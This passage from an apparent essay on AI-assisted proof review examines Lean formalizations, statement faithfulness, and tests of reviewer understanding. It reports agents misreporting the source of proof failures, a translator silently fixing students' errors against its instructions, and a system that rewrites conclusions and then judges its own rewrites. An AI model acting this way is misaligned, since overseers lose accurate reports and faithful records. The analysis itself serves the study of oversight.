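A formal proof is the most complete form of reconstruction. In Lean, the author has to state every assumption and justify every inference, so a missing case leaves an unproved goal. Checking each step then establishes that the conclusion follows. According to Lin and colleagues, OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science in August 2026, each with a Lean certificate. An overseer doesn't need to reread such proofs line by line, but still has to know whether the formal theorem matches what the mathematician meant.

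AI agents can repeatedly try to fix a proof when the statement itself is false. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a Lean library on statistical learning theory in which the agents mistranslated three statements and missed the mistakes in several rounds of their own checks. One statement used a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve, which works only if the curve keeps rising or keeps falling. The agents kept reporting gaps in the proofs and proposing larger and larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples showing that the statements were false. The paper recommends that people review every statement before agents try to prove it, and recheck the statement if a proof keeps failing.

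In those cases, the repeated failures were a clue. There is no such clue if the mistranslation happens to be true. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum:

| Version | What is different | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A | Says that the set isn't empty | Faithful and provable |
| B | Leaves out that condition | False for the empty set |
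| C | Lets the choice of "highest" point depend on the point it is compared with | Trivially true, since every point is as high as itself |

Lean accepts proofs of both A and C, so a reviewer who sees only that the proof passed can't tell which one was proved. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a similar problem with questions that ask for an answer rather than just a proof. A model asked to find every real x with x² = 4 can reply "the set of real x with x² = 4". Lean can verify that this reply is correct, even though the model hasn't solved the equation.

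*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes building AI translators that reliably preserve meaning as a major open problem. In one partial remedy, from *Beyond the Library* (2026), a model translates the Lean code back into ordinary language without seeing the original theorem, and a second model, the judge, compares the translation with that theorem. The system first deletes any comments in the code, because a comment that states the intended theorem could mislead the judge. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes a check on individual proof steps, in which a model scores whether the formal version of a step has the same objects, direction of implication, order of quantifiers and role in the proof. These checks rely on a model's judgment, so they bring back some of the uncertainty that Lean removed.

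A formalization can also state the theorem faithfully without following the written proof. The earlier argument that n² ≥ 2n for every integer except 1 contains the false claim that n² ≥ 3n whenever n ≥ 2. A model could prove the theorem in Lean by writing n² − 2n as n(n − 2), without using the false claim. An overseer could then rely on the theorem but not on the written proof, which matters if developers plan to train another model on that proof or use its method elsewhere.

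*AIProver* (2026) therefore includes a checklist for comparing the two proofs. The Lean version must use the same main lemmas, method and division into cases, and must not add assumptions. Matching the written argument can be difficult even for short proofs. In a test by Kambhamettu and colleagues, the written proof factored n² − 1 as (n + 1)(n − 1), but the Lean proof substituted n = 2k + 1. For one proof in their user study, the system recovered 19 of 22 links between statements.

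### Reconstructions that repair the flaw

Readers often interpret an unclear argument charitably. This can help them learn from it, but it can also hide problems from a reviewer. A charitable reviewer of the first proof that n² ≥ 2n might assume that the author meant to exclude n = 1, and then approve a different theorem from the one stated.

*LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts found that it misrepresented about 2% of correct steps (18 of 1,038) and about 19% of incorrect steps (22 of 117). The translations were therefore less reliable for incorrect steps, where a reviewer most needs them to be accurate.

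In 12 cases, the cause was a small error by the student. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and then multiply two matrices whose dimensions don't match. Lean can't process such a statement, so the translator kept revising it until Lean could, and this corrected the student's mistake. The translator did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning when the student was wrong.

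The system in *ReviewScore* can also hide a flaw, though it doesn't always, because it keeps revising an argument until the premises imply the conclusion. For the proof that n² ≥ 2n, the system could add the unstated premise that the two cases cover every integer, which a reviewer could then reject. But if the system changed the conclusion to exclude n = 1, the flaw would disappear. The final stage is meant to prevent such changes by judging whether the reconstruction is faithful, but the same model makes the changes and judges them.

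A safer procedure would keep the original conclusion and mark every premise the reviewer adds. The reviewer could then check whether each added premise is true and whether the author was entitled to leave it out. If the argument works only with a different conclusion, the reviewer should report that as a flaw and offer the repaired version separately.

### Testing whether a reviewer understood the argument

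A correct verdict is weak evidence of understanding, since graders often reject flawed proofs for the wrong reasons. Researchers can instead test understanding with questions about the argument. *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns exchanges between reviewers and authors into questions about what the authors did, how and why. GPT-5 scored highest of the 28 models tested, with 68.2% for correctness and completeness.

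That score measures how well a model can explain a paper as its authors would. The reference answers come from the authors' replies, and the researchers removed questions that readers couldn't answer from the paper alone. The removed questions may include those most useful for finding a structural flaw, such as what would have happened in a control group the authors never used.

Questions about dependencies are more revealing. Kambhamettu and colleagues asked students which steps a proof relied on and why its assumptions were necessary, among other things. Each student studied some proofs with the interactive tool and others with a chatbot. Their scores averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the tool and 1.67 with the chatbot. But when they had to put a scrambled proof from each group back in order, they did about equally well, with 93% and 95% of pairs of steps in the right order. Remembering the order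 of an argument's steps seems to take much less understanding than knowing why each one is there.

A reviewer who understands the structure should also be able to predict what fails without a given premise. One theorem in the interactive system is that x² − 1 is never prime for an integer x greater than 2. A natural proof writes x² − 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1) and notes that both factors are greater than 1. If x may equal 2, the reviewer should predict that the claim about the factors fails, because x − 1 is then 1 and the product is 3, which is prime. In the museum trip example, removing the entry cost should affect steps 5 and 6 but not step 3. Under Mukherjee and colleagues' definition of a premise, removing any premise should leave the step unsupported, so such questions are easy to generate.

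Scoring a reviewer's reconstruction against an expert's is harder, because two experts may divide an argument differently or disagree about which assumptions are too obvious to state, as the mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's experiment apparently did. A reviewer shouldn't lose marks for splitting one premise into two. It is fairer to compare what the reconstructions imply, such as which steps are essential and which single change would make the conclusion false.

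For all these tests, the sample should include arguments with known structural flaws. Researchers could ask a model to reconstruct each argument before judging it, then have experts check whether the reconstruction still contains the flaw. If it doesn't, a reviewer who reads the reconstruction can't find the flaw. A low detection rate would then be due to the reconstruction, and using a better reviewer wouldn't raise the rate.
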